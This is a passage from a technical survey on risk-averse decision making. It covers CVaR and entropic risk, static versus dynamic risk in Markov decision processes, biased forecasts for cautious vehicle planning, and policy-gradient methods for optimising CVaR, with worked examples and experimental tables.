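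Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion Making Under Uncertainty*, study when a random decision can beat every deterministic one. It cannot if the distribution is known and the risk measure is mixture-quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two cost distributions is never less risky than the less risky of the two. CVaR has this property because its formula is a minimum of expressions that are linear in the probabilities. When the distribution is uncertain, they find that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure there is some problem, with a nonconvex set of decisions, in which a random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one.

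Either result can apply to the pedestrian example, depending on what the 10% level represents. If the engineer trusts the forecast and the level reflects a dislike of bad luck, the figure for the mixture is 16.7 and randomising is pointless. If the level reflects doubt about the forecast, the figure is 10.7 and randomising helps.

Economists study the same effect in people's preferences. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a person who holds a set of probability distributions and chooses the option with the best worst-case expected utility. Such a person can strictly prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone, which is impossible for anyone who maximises expected utility under a single distribution. *Certified Decisions* (2025) notes that a decision-maker who cares only about the worst case and faces enough ambiguity always takes the safe action. It then considers a compromise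 that minimises a weighted average of the worst-case loss and the expected loss under one prior.

Hansen and Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, use the case in which the order of moves does not matter. In that case, a robust decision rule is also the ordinary optimal rule for someone who believes one particular distorted model, which must hold for a fixed biased predictor to work.

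Random plans are hard to defend in practice. Grand-Clément points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which a designer may struggle to explain to the system's users, for instance when choosing a patient's treatment. A car that sometimes keeps going because of a random draw would be at least as hard to justify.

### A problem that needs only one forecast

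In some problems, a single altered distribution gives exactly the risk-averse optimum. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, prove this for a job-assignment problem. Jobs arrive one at a time, and each job's value is unknown until it arrives. The decision-maker must then immediately assign the job to one of the remaining workers, each of whom can do only one job. The reward is the job's value multiplied by a number representing the worker's ability.

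Their risk measure takes two independent draws of the future and combines them, with weight 1 − κ on their average and weight κ on the worse of the two. The risk is the expectation of this combination, and the measure applies afresh at each step. Let F(s) be the probability that a job is worth at most s. The risk-averse optimal policy is then the risk-neutral optimal policy for jobs with the distribution

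G = F + κF(1 − F)

G is a weighted average of two probabilities. The probability that the lower of two draws is at most s, 1 − (1 − F)², has weight κ, and the original F has weight 1 − κ. If job values are uniform between 0 and 1 and κ is 0.5, the chance that a job is worth less than 0.5 rises from 50% to 62.5% under G, and the average value falls from 0.5 to 0.417. When two jobs remain, a risk-neutral decision-maker gives the better worker to the present job if it is worth more than 0.5, while a risk-averse one does so if it is worth more than 0.417, because it expects less from the last job.

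One distribution is enough because the same future is the bad case for every possible assignment. Whichever worker takes the present job, the value of the remaining workers never falls when the next job is worth more, so the worse of two futures is always the one with the less valuable job. In the pedestrian example, by contrast, the outcome that is worse under plan A is better under plan C.

The same reasoning applies to CVaR, because a plan's costs affect its worst-case forecast only through the order in which they place the outcomes. Plans whose costs place the outcomes in the same order therefore have the same worst-case forecast, and a risk-neutral planner given that forecast computes the exact CVaR of each.

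The KL-closest forecast does not have this advantage, because it depends on the size of the costs as well as their order. In the example with three outcomes, the forecast fitted to costs of 0, 10 and 100 was (0.365, 0.094, 0.541). A second plan with costs of 0, 10 and 20 has a CVaR of 15. The shared worst-case forecast of (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives this plan an expected cost of 15, but the KL-closest forecast fitted to the first plan gives only 11.8.

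Ruszczyński and Zhang trained policies for eight jobs and eight workers, setting κ to 0.5 for the risk-averse policies, and tested each policy over 10,000 episodes. In the random version, a job yields its full value with a probability equal to the worker's ability and otherwise yields nothing.

| Rewards | Policy | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Risk-neutral | 2.4488 | 0.6076 |
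| Deterministic | Risk-averse | 2.4320 | 0.5848 |
| Random | Risk-neutral | 2.4515 | 0.8822 |
| Random | Risk-averse | 2.4273 | 0.8713 |

With deterministic rewards, the risk-averse policy reduced the average reward by 0.7% and the standard deviation by 3.8%. With random rewards, it reduced the average by 1.0% and the standard deviation by 1.2%. The 1.2% reduction is small enough to be sampling error if the two policies were tested on separate episodes. The proof does not cover random rewards, because a valuable job may then yield no reward, so a low job value is no longer the only kind of bad luck. Ruszczyński and Zhang attribute the small differences to how little of the risk a policy can control in this problem.

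The risk-averse policies were trained on the risk measure itself, not produced by an ordinary planner given G. The figures therefore measure how much risk aversion changes the outcome. The claim that a fixed distribution would lead to the same policy depends on the proof.

### A separate forecast for each plan

When different outcomes are bad for different candidate plans, an exact biased predictor has to be plan-conditioned, meaning that it takes the plan as an input and produces a different forecast for each. In the pedestrian example, it would forecast 50% slow pedestrians for plan A and 0% for plan C, and any forecast would do for plan B. The risk-neutral planner would then compute 50 for plan A, 12 for plan C and 11 for plan B, and pick plan B.

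Nishimura and colleagues define their biased forecast this way, and the network that biases it can take the robot's future path as an input.

Conditioning the predictor on the plan increases the computation needed for prediction. Suppose a planner compares 100 candidate plans, and the pedestrian does not react to the car. With an unbiased predictor, the planner can draw 64 futures once and use them for every candidate, which takes 64 decoder runs and 6,400 evaluations of the cost function. A plan-conditioned predictor that needs only four samples per candidate takes 400 decoder runs and 400 cost evaluations, plus 100 runs of the network that sets the bias.

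At these sample sizes, the plan-conditioned predictor runs the decoder less often only if there are fewer than 16 candidates. It always evaluates fewer costs, so the better choice depends on which step is slower. A graphics processor can run many predictions in parallel, which may avoid much of the delay from the extra predictions. If pedestrians do react to the car, an accurate unbiased predictor also needs the candidate plan as an input, so the planner can no longer reuse one set of futures for all candidates.

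A compromise that takes less computation is to bias the forecast for one initial plan and search for improvements near it, as Nishimura and colleagues did in simulation. For recorded traffic, they made the forecast without the planned path, and they acknowledge that it may then concentrate on an outcome that is not the most dangerous for the plan the car follows.

Candidate plans can share one worst-case forecast without any error in CVaR if the pedestrian's possible movements rank in the same order, from least to most dangerous, under each plan. This is often true of plans that all pass behind the pedestrian at slightly different speeds. A plan that passes in front needs a separate forecast because different movements are dangerous for it.

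## What changes when decisions follow one another

In the examples so far, the planner picked one plan and kept to it. A robot on a longer trip makes many decisions and sees the result of each before making the next. An engineer can then apply a risk measure to the total cost of the trip or to every step in turn, and the answers can differ widely.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which the predictor supplies. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

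A planner that minimises expected total cost can work backwards from the end of the trip. Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. The discount factor γ is usually 1 for a trip of fixed length, where V also depends on the number of steps left, and slightly below 1 for a process with no end. This method is called dynamic programming. It keeps long problems manageable because V(s) contains all the information about the future that the planner needs, and the planner can ignore the past.

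### Risk of the whole trip and risk at each step

Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the total cost. Dynamic risk applies it at every step, to the cost of that step plus the risk of everything after it. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) sorts the literature by this distinction.

Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions and has an independent 10% chance of blocking traffic at each. Its operator pays a fine of 100 each time it does. The total fine is 0 with probability 81%, 100 with probability 18% and 200 with probability 1%, so the expected total is 20. The worst 10% of trips consists of the 1% with two fines and another 9% with one fine. Static CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 200 + 0.09 × 100)/0.1 = 110.

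The planner calculates dynamic CVaR backwards, starting at the second junction. The robot has a 10% chance of a fine of 100 there, so the average cost over the worst 10% of cases, the CVaR, is 100. At the first junction, the planner adds this 100 to the cost there, which again has a 10% chance of being 100. The CVaR of the sum is 200. This is the worst possible total cost, which occurs on only one trip in a hundred.

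The gap grows on longer trips. With 100 junctions and a 1% chance of a fine at each, the expected total is 100, static CVaR over the worst 10% is about 300, and dynamic CVaR is 1,000. Dynamic CVaR is higher because it allows for bad luck at every junction, whereas bad luck at some junctions usually comes with good luck at others, which limits the total.

Dynamic CVaR also depends on when information arrives. If the operator learned about both fines only at the end of the trip, the whole trip would count as one step and dynamic CVaR would be 110, although the distribution of the total would be the same. Grand-Clément regards this dependence on timing as one of the main problems with dynamic risk. He reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only measures without this problem are entropic risk and its limits, the expected cost and the worst cost. At σ = 0.01 and without discounting,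 entropic risk is 15.9 for one junction and 31.7 for both, whether the planner computes it in one step or two. Among coherent measures, only the expected cost and the worst cost avoid the problem.

### A shifted model for each step

Dynamic risk has its own Bellman equation, with a risk measure in place of the average:

V(s) = min over a of ρ(c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

Here ρ uses the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). If ρ is coherent, it equals a worst-case expected cost over an ambiguity set, so the equation becomes

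V(s) = min over a of max over q in Q(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · [c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For CVaR, the limit of 1/α now applies to the probability of each next state. This is the equation of a robust MDP, in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities. The opponent picks them separately for each state and action, a condition called (s, a)-rectangularity. Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, note that under this condition dynamic programming can find an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and makes no random choices.

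Let q* be the opponent's choice at the solution. Replacing the maximum with q* gives an ordinary expected-cost Bellman equation for an MDP with transition probabilities q*. This equation has only one solution when γ is below 1 or the trip has a fixed length. A risk-neutral planner that uses q* as its step-by-step model therefore computes the same V and picks the same actions as a planner that minimises dynamic risk. In the two-junction example, q* makes a fine certain at each junction, so the expected total is 200.

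The step-by-step model avoids the conflict between plans A and C because q* can differ between actions. It takes the next action as an input but not the rest of the plan, because it assumes the planner will act optimally afterwards. It may understate the dynamic risk of suboptimal policies, but never by enough to make one look better than an optimal policy.

q* is hard to find because it depends on V. An engineer has to either solve the risk-averse problem first or learn the model and the values together. Changing the cost function generally requires a new model.

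Zhang and colleagues prove a more general equivalence between MDPs with convex risk measures and what they call soft robust MDPs. In a soft robust MDP, the opponent may choose any transition probabilities but incurs a penalty at each step for departing from P. If the penalty is the one in the risk measure's dual representation, the two problems have the same optimal value, and every policy that depends only on the current state has the same value in both. The opponent can change its model from step to step, but this gives it no advantage.

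For entropic risk, when a step's cost depends only on the state and action, the opponent's model is

q*(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(σV(s′))

The tilt shifts probability towards states from which the remaining trip is expensive. The excess caution of a planner that ignores the penalty builds up over the trip. At σ = 0.01, the tilt raises the chance of a fine from 10% to 23.2% at each junction, so the expected total under the tilted predictions is 46.4, compared with an entropic risk of 31.7. The engineer can correct this by deducting the penalty from the cost of each step, but that means changing the planner's cost function as well as its predictor.

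A robust MDP with one ambiguity set still uses a single margin for both bad luck and errors in the predictor. Han and colleagues separate them by applying two risk measures at each step, an inner one for chance outcomes and an outer one for doubt about the transition probabilities. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the true income distribution. The policymaker chooses the 5% out of concern for the poor, and can account for doubt about the data separately by averaging that group's income over the worst half of the plausible distributions.

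### Why static risk needs a memory

The robot can now choose at the second junction between driving on, with the same 10% chance of a fine, and taking a detour that always costs 20.

| At the second junction | Expected total | Static CVaR, worst 10% | Dynamic CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 20 | 110 | 200 |
| Take the detour | 30 | 120 | 120 |

A planner that minimises static CVaR decides before the trip to drive on. This gives a CVaR of 110, and no policy achieves a lower one, even if it reacts to what happened at the first junction. Suppose the robot then incurs a fine at the first junction, and the planner recomputes CVaR for the rest of the trip. Driving on now has a CVaR of 100 and the detour has a CVaR of 20, so the planner switches to the detour. Abandoning a plan in this way, after an event the plan already allowed for, is called time inconsistency.

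This happens because the two calculations count different trips. The calculation made before departure counts every trip with a fine at the first junction, since the fine alone puts a trip in the worst 10%. The choice after a fine therefore depends on the average further cost, which is 10 for driving on and 20 for the detour. The later calculation counts only the worst tenth of those trips.

For this reason the usual Bellman equation does not work for static CVaR. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contrasts this with the case of a single decision, where CVaR is easy to compute. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly.

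Static CVaR can also be expressed through a biased model, but the biased probabilities must depend on what has already happened. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed that static CVaR equals the expected cost under worst-case modelling errors within a fixed budget. Grand-Clément writes this budget as a limit on a product of ratios, one for each step. Each ratio is the biased probability of what happened divided by its original probability, and their product over the trip may not exceed 1/α. Dynamic CVaR instead allows a ratio of up to 1/α at every step. At the 10% level, the product over two junctions can therefore reach 100, which is enough to make the one-in-a-hundred trip with two fines certain.

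Because the static budget covers the whole trip, the bias at one junction depends on how much of the budget is left. For static CVaR over the worst 20%, the budget is 5. If the robot drives through both junctions, static CVaR is 100, and only one model in the ambiguity set attains it. In that model, the chance of a fine at the first junction is 50% instead of 10%, which uses the whole budget of 5. After a fine, the remaining budget is 1, so the chance of a fine at the second junction stays at 10%. The model also lowers the chance of no fine at the first junction from 90% to 50%, so after that outcome the remaining budget is 9 and the chance of a fine at the second junction rises to 90%.

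The robot is in the same place with the same choices in both cases, yet the forecast is 10% or 90% depending on its history. A model that sees only the current state cannot produce both. (Over the worst 10%, a model without memory happens to be enough. It makes a fine certain at the first junction and leaves the second at 10%, for a total of 110.)

Static entropic risk needs no such memory when there is no discounting, because its penalty is the sum of the penalties for each step. Entropic value at risk does need memory, because its limit on KL divergence applies to the whole trip. Grand-Clément warns that such limits, which link different states and times, typically make the optimisation difficult. He derives these models only for a fixed policy, not for finding the best one.

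### A decomposition that fails for choosing policies

Chow and colleagues tried to make that search possible by treating the remaining budget as part of the state. They started from a formula by Pflug and Pichler that splits CVaR after the first step:

CVaR_α(C) = max over w of Σ w_s · CVaR_β(C | s), with β = α · w_s / p_s

Here p_s is the original probability of reaching state s and w_s is the biased probability, which may not exceed p_s/α. Each state has its own level β for the rest of the trip. If the bias raises a state's probability to this limit, β is 100% and only the average further cost matters. If the bias makes a state less likely, β is smaller than α and the planner must be more cautious for the rest of the trip. In the example with the worst 20%, β is 100% after a fine and 11.1% otherwise.

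The formula is correct for a fixed policy. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the planner pick the best action separately for each state and each level. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed with a small counterexample that this can give the wrong answer (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

The original example uses rewards, which we convert to costs by subtracting each from 100. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always costs 90. In state 1, the planner can choose a safe action that costs 100 or a gamble that costs 150 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise. CVaR, the average cost over the worst 50% of cases, is 100 with the safe action and 114 with the gamble, so the safe action is better.

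| Biased probability of state 1 | Value with the safe action | Value with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 94 | 114 |
| 60% | 96 | 96 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 |

The CVaR of each action is the highest value in its column. The decomposition instead takes the lower value in each row and then the highest of those, which gives 96, lower than the CVaR of any policy. At 60% the two actions tie, so the algorithm may return the gamble, which has a CVaR of 114.

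The decomposition makes the opponent commit to a forecast before the planner chooses. This lowers the value, as it did when plan B cost 11, and dividing the risk levels more finely does not help.

Several later algorithms used the same step, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula works for a fixed policy. They also found that a decomposition for entropic value at risk, published in 2022, fails even for a fixed policy. They corrected it for fixed policies, but the corrected version still fails when the planner optimises the policy.

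Value at risk, however, has a decomposition that also works for choosing policies. In its formula, the levels and the policy are both chosen to improve the result, so the order of the two choices does not matter. This is of limited use for safety, given how value at risk treated plan A.

### Keeping track of the cost so far

A more direct remedy for static CVaR is to add the cost so far to the state. Han and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with using this method to reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect it. It starts from the minimisation formula for CVaR:

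min over policies of CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · min over policies of E[max(0, C − t)] }

Both the planner and the threshold t now minimise, so we can change their order without any error. For a fixed t, the planner has to minimise the average amount by which the total exceeds t. It can do this if it knows how much of t remains, so the state becomes the pair (s, z), where z is t minus the cost so far. The Bellman equation is

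V(s, z) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, z − c(s, a, s′))

and at the end of the trip V equals max(0, −z).

For the robot with the detour, CVaR is lowest at t = 100. If the robot is fined at the first junction, z falls to 0. Driving on then exceeds the threshold by 10 on average and the detour by 20, so the robot drives on. If it isn't fined, z stays at 100 and neither choice can exceed the threshold. The average excess is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and CVaR is 100 + 1/0.1 = 110. The plan also remains optimal at the second junction, because the planner still uses the threshold set at the start.

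With this method, the predictor remains unbiased and the planner risk-neutral. The final cost and the extra state variable make the plan cautious. An engineer can therefore keep an existing expected-cost planner and minimise static CVaR without biasing the predictor, provided that the planner can handle a larger state and a new cost function.

The larger state can require much more memory and computation. If a trip has 100 steps and each costs a whole number from 0 to 100, the total has 10,001 possible values, and the table of V may need to be about 10,000 times larger. One table covers every starting threshold, so the search for t adds little computation. If costs are not whole numbers, z is continuous and the planner needs an approximation. Hau and colleagues note that many researchers considered the method inefficient for this reason. The flawed decomposition was attractive because its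 risk level always stays between 0 and 1.

Dynamic CVaR needs no extra variable, so the table is no larger than in the risk-neutral problem. Finding the worst-case probabilities at each update takes slightly more computation than taking an average.

### Which risk each approach targets

A predictor that biases one transition at a time, given the current state and action, targets dynamic risk. Once the biased model is available, planning takes no longer than in the risk-neutral problem, but the caution compounds over the steps. Using a milder risk level at each step can offset this, although the right level depends on the trip. To match static CVaR over the worst 10%, dynamic CVaR would have to use the worst 18% at each step for the trip with two junctions and the worst 33% for the trip with 100.

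A predictor that biases whole trajectories, like the one Nishimura and colleagues trained, targets the static risk of one plan over the period it forecasts. It can represent the dependence on history that static risk requires, because it assigns a probability to each complete sequence of movements. Targeting static risk this way assumes that the car follows the plan to the end. A car that replans several times a second applies a static measure to the next few seconds each time, so it can abandon its earlier plan, like the robot that planned to drive on and then took the detour. The same applies to an online planner that minimises CVaR with an unbiased predictor, so neither approach minimises the static risk of the whole journey.

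Direct risk optimisation can target either dynamic or static risk. Training a policy with the risk-sensitive Bellman equation optimises dynamic risk, and the policy needs only the current state as input. Training on the CVaR of whole trips optimises static risk, but in general the policy can reach the optimum only if its inputs also include the cost so far.

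## Experiments on training a policy on a risk measure

Engineers usually train a policy for low static CVaR with a policy gradient method. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, often neural network weights, and gives each action a probability in each state. The algorithm runs the policy many times, usually in a simulator, then changes θ to make actions from low-cost runs more likely and actions from high-cost runs less likely.

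### Learning from the worst runs

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, adapted this method to CVaR. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and record the total cost of each run.
2. Sort the runs by cost and find the threshold v, the lowest cost among the worst fraction α.
3. Discard every run that cost less than v.
4. Make the actions in the remaining runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run's cost exceeds v.

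The estimate of the gradient of CVaR is

(1/(αN)) · Σ (C_i − v) · ∇ log π_θ(run i)

where the sum covers the runs with cost C_i of at least v. The last factor is the direction in which θ would have to move to make the actions of run i more likely, and the algorithm moves θ the opposite way. Transition probabilities drop out of the formula because θ does not affect them. The algorithm therefore needs no predictor, only a simulator or a real system in which to run the policy.

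With 1,000 runs and α = 5%, only 50 runs inform the update. One of the 50 sets the threshold and has a weight of zero. The other 950 runs only help to locate the threshold.

An ordinary policy gradient stays correct on average if any constant is subtracted from the costs, but the CVaR version is correct only if that constant is v. Suppose a policy picks plan A from the pedestrian example 92% of the time and plan B, at a cost of 8, the rest of the time. The worst 10% of cases then consists of collisions (4.6%) and uses of plan B (5.4%). CVaR rises by 0.46 for each extra percentage point of plan A, and the formula gives this slope. Without subtracting v, the estimated slope is −0.04, because the algorithm treats harmless uses of plan B as failures when they fall in the worst tenth. It would therefore choose plan A more often. Tamar and colleagues show that this kind of error can be arbitrarily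 large.

They tested their method on Tetris, in which the player stacks falling blocks and clears full rows. Clearing one, two, three or four rows at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so a player could take small, safe gains or build up for a larger one. Each update used 1,000 games with α = 5%. Compared with an ordinary policy gradient, the CVaR method had a somewhat lower average score but a better CVaR, and its final policy had fewer very low scores in 10,000 test games. The two policies differed most in how they treated wells, which are deep gaps between filled columns. The CVaR policy avoided creating wells, which can score many points when filled but make the stack higher while left open.

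At α = 1%, the researchers used 200 games per update, so only two games fell in the tail. One of them set the threshold, which left a single game to determine the update. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast.

### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identify two problems with this kind of training, one of which is that it discards samples. At α = 5%, a CVaR update uses only the worst one in twenty runs, so its gradient estimate is much noisier than an ordinary update's from the same number of runs. They prove that sampling only from the worst fraction α would reduce the variance of the estimate to at most α times its former value, which would make up for the discarded samples.

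The other problem, which they call blindness to success, is that good strategies may never appear in the worst 5%. Their example is a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32 points. In 20% of runs a guard stands on the short path and takes a random payment that averages 32 points. The short path has a better average score than the long path but a worse CVaR.

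Early in training, most runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and each of these scores −32. If all the runs in the worst 5% have this score, the threshold is also −32 and every selected run has a weight of zero. The gradient is then zero and the policy stops changing, even if other runs in the same batch found the target.

To escape, the policy would need a batch in which fewer than 5% of runs have the lowest score. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if at least 25% of the policy's runs have the lowest score and each update uses 400 runs, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the proportion of lowest-scoring runs in each batch tends to be closer to the true proportion.

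In one experiment, the standard CVaR method took the long path in up to half the runs of a batch. None of those runs was in the worst 5%, so the method did not learn to prefer that path. Starting from a policy trained on average reward did not help, because that policy favoured the short path.

### Over-sampling hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues change the standard method in two ways. They begin with α at 100%, which is ordinary risk-neutral training, and gradually lower α to the target over the first 80% of updates. This exposes the algorithm to successful runs. They also add a sampler that makes hard conditions more frequent. In the maze, the sampler can change the probability of a guard and the average payment. After each batch, it moves these settings towards the conditions in the worst runs.

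The algorithm then corrects for the over-sampling. If a condition appears four times as often as normal, each run under it has a quarter of the usual weight, so the objective is still the CVaR under the original conditions. The researchers keep the weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, so a condition that appears 20 times as often as normal counts four times too much.

The agent learned the long path only when the researchers made both changes. The gradual schedule alone led to the short path, and the sampler alone did not reduce the method's blindness. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler keeps training cautious while α is still high. But exact weights would cancel the sampler's effect on the average update, so the limits on the weights may account for part of this caution.

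Their driving task is closer to the pedestrian example. A car with a reaction delay of 0.7 seconds must follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leader picks a new action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with a probability of 0.2% each time, so about 4% of runs include an emergency stop. At α = 1%, the new method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, which was trained only on average reward. The new policy kept a longer distance from the leader, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the risk-neutral policy's rare accidents.

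In a third task, the policy decided how many servers to run for a website with rare surges in traffic. The standard CVaR method kept eight servers on at all times. The new method kept five and added more during a surge, which gave a better CVaR and a smaller loss in average performance.

This method trains the policy on a biased distribution of conditions and optimises the risk measure directly. As in importance sampling, the weights are meant to remove the bias from the objective. The sampler has to adapt throughout training because which conditions are dangerous depends on the policy, just as the dangerous pedestrian speed differed between plans A and C. Once the agent in the maze had learned the long path, the guard no longer affected its score, and the sampler drifted back towards the original probabilities. The researchers always draw 20% of runs from the original conditions to avoid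 missing changes in which conditions are dangerous.

The method needs some control over the training conditions. A simulator usually allows this. A company collecting driving data can choose its roads and hours, but it cannot control when other drivers brake.

### Using more of each batch

Two later methods avoid the need to control the conditions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks require caution only in some states. A driver on an empty highway can behave in the same way whether or not they are risk-averse. Their policy is a mixture:

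π(a | s) = w(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · πₙ(a | s)

Here πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is a weight that can differ between states. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. In most of the tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning trains πₙ on all the stored runs, so the runs outside the tail are still useful. πₙ also raises the scores of the worst runs, which makes a flat tail less likely.

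They tested the mixture on a small maze in which one square on the shortest path gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. At α = 10% and 50 runs per update, plain CVaR training had only five runs to learn from in each update and failed, while the mixture learned the safer path. The researchers supplied the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance, which made the problem considerably easier because the safer path differs from that policy's path mainly at the start.

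Luo and colleagues added random rewards for landing on the right half of the ground in LunarLander, a standard simulation of a spacecraft landing. The mixture had about the same average score as risk-neutral training but landed on the left more often. In two simulations of walking robots, it also learned to move away from a noisy region, while robots trained with plain CVaR stayed near the starting point. Plain CVaR training succeeded at balancing a pendulum while avoiding a noisy region. Luo and colleagues did not study tasks that require caution almost everywhere.

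*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* uses the fact that CVaR over the worst 10% is the average of all the quantiles between 0 and 10%. Quantiles, unlike CVaR, can be decomposed step by step when choosing a policy, so every step of every run can contribute to learning. A neural network predicts the quantiles of the remaining reward from each state. During a run, the algorithm compares the reward so far with these predictions to find which quantile the run is following. It then adjusts the policy according to whether the result was better or worse than predicted at that quantile. The method adds this quantile gradient to the ordinary CVaR gradient, and the designer can reduce its weight to zero late in training.

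The experiments used ten random seeds and 20 runs per update. Each update therefore had two runs in the tail for the maze, where α was 10%, and four for LunarLander and the pendulum, where α was 20%.

| Method | Maze | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | Failed | Slower to reach high scores | Cautious but slow to learn |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than plain CVaR | Faster than plain CVaR |
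| Return capping | High scores, not always the safe path | High scores, less cautious | High scores, often in the noisy region |
| CVaR with quantile gradients | Safe path | Landed on the left in nearly all runs | High scores and cautious |

Return capping, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues, gives no credit for reward above a threshold. The comparison leaves out Greenberg and colleagues' method because that method requires control over the simulator's randomness. Adding the quantile gradient gave the best performance in all three tasks, but nobody has proved that repeated quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. Combining the quantile gradient with over-sampling or return capping is also future work.

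### What the simulated tasks can test

The designers of these tasks usually put the danger in a known place. In LunarLander, for example, landing on the left is cautious by design, so researchers can check directly whether an algorithm learned to be cautious and how many runs it needed. A simulator can also supply enough runs to measure the tail, which takes many because even 10,000 test runs contain only 100 in the worst 1%.

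Most of the tasks provide less evidence about how much performance a policy loses by being cautious. The noise added in LunarLander and the pendulum task averages zero, so a policy that avoids it loses little or no reward on average. In traffic, by contrast, slowing down for every pedestrian definitely delays the car. The guarded maze and the server task do include a trade-off between caution and performance.

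A task can also fail to separate caution from inactivity. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* drops the two walking robots that Luo and colleagues used, because a robot could score highly while wandering near its starting point. The 2026 paper describes designing tasks with meaningful risk aversion as a research problem in its own right.

The researchers trained and evaluated each policy on the same task, so the results do not measure robustness to distribution shift. If real drivers brake hard five times as often as the simulated leader, the 28% improvement may not hold. The researchers also did not test a risk-neutral planner with a biased predictor, so the results do not show which of the two approaches works better.

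### Where training can stop

Tamar and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a local optimum, provided that the number of runs per update grows slowly during training. The number must grow because estimating the threshold from a limited batch biases the gradient. The proof assumes that total rewards vary continuously, so it does not cover the flat tail in the guarded maze. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a very small random amount to discrete rewards. This satisfies the assumption, but runs that previously had the same score then differ only by noise, which gives the policy little to learn from.

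For dynamic risk, *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* shows that training can stop far from the best policy even with exact gradients. In its example, a policy chooses between an option that costs 1 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, and an option that always costs 0.5. It picks the uncertain option with probability θ. If θ is above 12.5%, the worst 10% of cases all cost 1, so CVaR is 1 and small changes in θ don't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero and training stops, even though always choosing the fixed cost would halve CVaR.

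The 2021 paper proves that policy gradients on a dynamic coherent risk measure can stop short of the global optimum, by a gap that depends on the task and the degree of risk aversion. Policy gradients on expected cost have no such gap when the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action, because any policy that the method can no longer improve is then a global optimum. The gap arises because the worst-case forecast changes with the policy. If the biased model is fixed, training again minimises expected cost and the gap disappears. Training then finds the best policy for that model, which is also the best risk-averse policy only if the bias is right.

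*Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) proves a stronger result for a broad family of measures that reshape the probabilities of outcomes before averaging. The algorithm uses the curvature of the objective as well as its slope. This lets it avoid saddle points, where the slope is zero but some nearby policies are better. The number of runs it needs grows as ε^(−3.5), where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many runs.

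The result still concerns local optima. CVaR belongs to the family, but the proof does not appear to cover it, because the proof assumes that the function that reshapes the probabilities is smooth and CVaR's has a corner. In the experiments, the algorithm found risk-seeking policies with higher average rewards than those its risk-neutral version found, so this is not evidence about training for caution.

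### Changing the cost and keeping the forecast

Adding the cost so far to the state was an example of a third route, which changes the cost function but leaves the forecast unbiased and the planner risk-neutral. A single decision has no earlier costs to track. For a fixed threshold t, the minimisation formula for CVaR then simply replaces each cost C with

t + max(0, C − t)/α

The lowest average of this modified cost over all plans and thresholds is the lowest CVaR.

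This solves the version of the pedestrian example in which plan B costs 11 and no fixed forecast leads a risk-neutral planner to choose it. With the original 5% forecast and α = 10%, the average modified costs are:

| Threshold t | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 110 | 114 |
| 11 | 55.5 | 11 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

At t = 0 every cost is ten times its original value, so the planner still ranks the plans by expected cost and picks plan A. For any t between 6.3 and 12 it picks plan B. Above 12, plans B and C tie because neither can cost more than the threshold. The lowest value across all plans and thresholds is 11, which is plan B's CVaR.

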